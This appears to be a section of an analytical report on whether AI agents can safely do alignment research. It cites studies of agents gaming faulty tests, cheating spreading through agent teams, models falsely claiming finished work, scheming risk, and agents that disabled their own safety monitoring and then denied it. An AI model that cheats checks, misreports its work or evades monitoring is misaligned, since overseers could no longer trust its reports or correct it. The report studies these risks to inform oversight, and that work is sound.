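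Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception and flattery. For each failure, five agents proposed methods and tried them on small models. In all ten cases, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. For seven of the failures, the team collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the best AI method beat the best human idea every time. This comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The winning score was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

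The study also shows how a safety check can miss a problem. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, in several by about 10 to 12 points, but the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could have been due to chance, but ten out of ten are much harder to explain that way, even though some of the runs started from the same model.

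In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is encouraging for the plan to have each model help align the next. But the scores came from an automated audit, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that a new model is safe is research of that kind, so the premise still holds for some of the most important claims.

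A scheming system would have a reason to hide flaws in research about itself or its successors. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. He also thought the first systems able to match top experts at alignment research might not scheme, particularly if they had limited tasks and no long-term goals. If they did scheme, developers might detect it. As a last resort, developers could use such systems only for work they could check very thoroughly, though he called this option scary.

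Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even without scheming, because a system that has learned to satisfy reviewers may make errors that favor approval. They cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. If an AI doing alignment research had the same habit, it might report that a safety method worked when it had not.

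**Approval of unsafe systems.** Developers can reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper they read is sound. Suppose a company initially thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to about 1,000 to 1. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the odds are only 2 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to be more common in research done by AI, because the agents share the same training, and harder to notice, because there are so many papers.

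The main objection is that developers can correct a mistaken approval if they introduce a model gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures in a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, which appeared during limited internal use. The company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. It later allowed limited internal use again (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026).

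This worked because the failures appeared while the damage was still manageable. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a much more capable model could cause a catastrophe the first time it failed. A deceptive model might also behave well until it had more freedom. Gradual introduction therefore makes the conclusion less likely only if dangerous behavior appears on a small scale first.

### Cheating and neglect in teams of agents

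Laboratories increasingly use teams of agents for research, and checking each agent separately can miss problems that arise only in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

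One of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one sentence in their instructions told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, four of 68 did.

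Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's records, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. The records still showed them code that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, most agents copied it despite a warning.

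Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30 percent of agents were cheating, or 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread quickly, but it doesn't measure how often cheating starts in real research.

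One response is to limit what agents can see of each other's work, but this could make them less productive. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where their agents shared results, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. Each figure comes from a single run. A better compromise may be to reject cheats and also remove them from the shared record.

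Teams can also neglect safety without anyone cheating. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach the safety target and discharging the rest would have cost an average of $1,445.

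The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running each setup about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

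Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. The gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors. They found weaker evidence for this explanation in the news task.

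Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to give every agent the safety requirements in writing. A laboratory could do the same for a research project by making someone responsible for the final conclusion as well as for each experiment. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so the remedy may work less well for other models.

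Agents have also interfered with oversight in real use. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while working on other tasks, and that one had then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI knows more about these agents than outsiders do, so its uncertainty shows how hard it can be to tell an honest error from deception.

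### Whether a shortage of evaluation makes AI safer

A shortage of evaluation could make AI safer by slowing takeoff and giving people more time to prepare. But METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, so this slowdown may not be happening yet.

The delay also depends on laboratories choosing to wait. OpenAI slowed its development in 2026 after several incidents with its agents, as TechSpot reported in August, though it did not say when the slowdown began or would end. That slowdown resulted from the company's decision rather than from the shortage itself.

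A shortage might instead tempt developers to skip checks, since a firm can profit from unchecked work while others bear much of the damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a change that could look like a step toward fewer checks. The article also gives the argument for the split, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work alongside the engineers may have more influence. A reorganization alone does not show that a company is checking less. Better evidence would be how many problems the company found before and after the change, and what it did about them.

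The shortage could also slow safety research more than capabilities research. A capabilities researcher can often see whether a score has improved and try again after a failure. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter adds that revenue ultimately provides an objective measure of capability, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment.

Amdahl's law shows how large the difference could become. Suppose a capability project and the safety research it requires would each take two years at today's pace. Suppose AI then makes 90 percent of the capability work instantaneous but only 50 percent of the safety work, because the other half of the safety work needs human judgment. The capability project would take about ten weeks, and the safety research would take a year.

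The gap may be smaller for two reasons. Carlsmith notes that many alignment experiments need much less computing power than capability experiments, which would help safety researchers if chips were the main limit. Companies also lose money when a model cheats on ordinary coding tasks, so they have a commercial reason to get better at evaluation. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose results are among the best evidence that AI can do alignment research, worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but some dangerous behavior may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

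Safety research falling behind seems the most serious of these possibilities, because it could happen even if takeoff is slow. A shortage that delayed capabilities by a year and safety research by three would give people more time but leave them less prepared for each new model. It would also increase the temptation to skip checks, since models would be finished before the safety work they needed.

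### Outside evaluators, audits and limits on generation

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to approve a model, but they need to see enough to judge it. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later report, also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access lets reviewers test a company's argument, but they could easily miss a problem they did not know to ask about.

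Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

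Working inside a company should help evaluators find problems that nobody there has noticed or wants to mention, but their capacity is small. If each of METR's six evaluators at Anthropic spent half the week on two-hour checks, they would finish 60 a week and need five weeks for a sample of 300. They would do better to concentrate on the evidence behind major decisions. Redactions could also weaken public trust. Anthropic, for example, withheld most of the evidence about the pace of its research that METR had found most informative.

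Evaluators also need money and good security. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents, though it believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information. Evaluators become more attractive targets as they learn more about a company's models.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. This is good evidence that at least one developer will give up a planned product over a failed test, but it does not show how many flaws the tests miss. A company may also still use a shelved model internally, which is where AI does research on AI. OpenAI's decision in July to pause internal access was more relevant to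 that risk.

The law could make some checks compulsory. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These developers could then no longer save money by skipping an audit. But annual audits may be too infrequent, because companies release several models a year and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Their value will also depend on whether auditors examine the evidence that a model is safe or mainly confirm that the company followed its own procedures.

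The most direct response is to generate only as much research as people can check. If this limit applied to all research, a laboratory whose agents produce 6,000 results a week and whose staff can check 60 would have to give up 99 percent of its output. If it applied only to results that affect whether a model is safe to use, the laboratory might lose very little output, and its agents could continue other work under automatic monitoring. TechSpot reports an estimate that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, that would reduce the agents' work by about 17 percent.

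AI might also condense the important research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one agent distill a large body of work into a few new studies for people to check. A second agent would then try to predict the original work's conclusions from these studies, and its accuracy would show how much information had survived. People would have less to read, but the new studies could reproduce any errors in the original work.

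A company that limits its own research may fall behind competitors that do not. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important but doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. A limit that covers only safety decisions requires much less restraint, and an auditor could verify compliance by asking which results a decision relied on and who had checked them.
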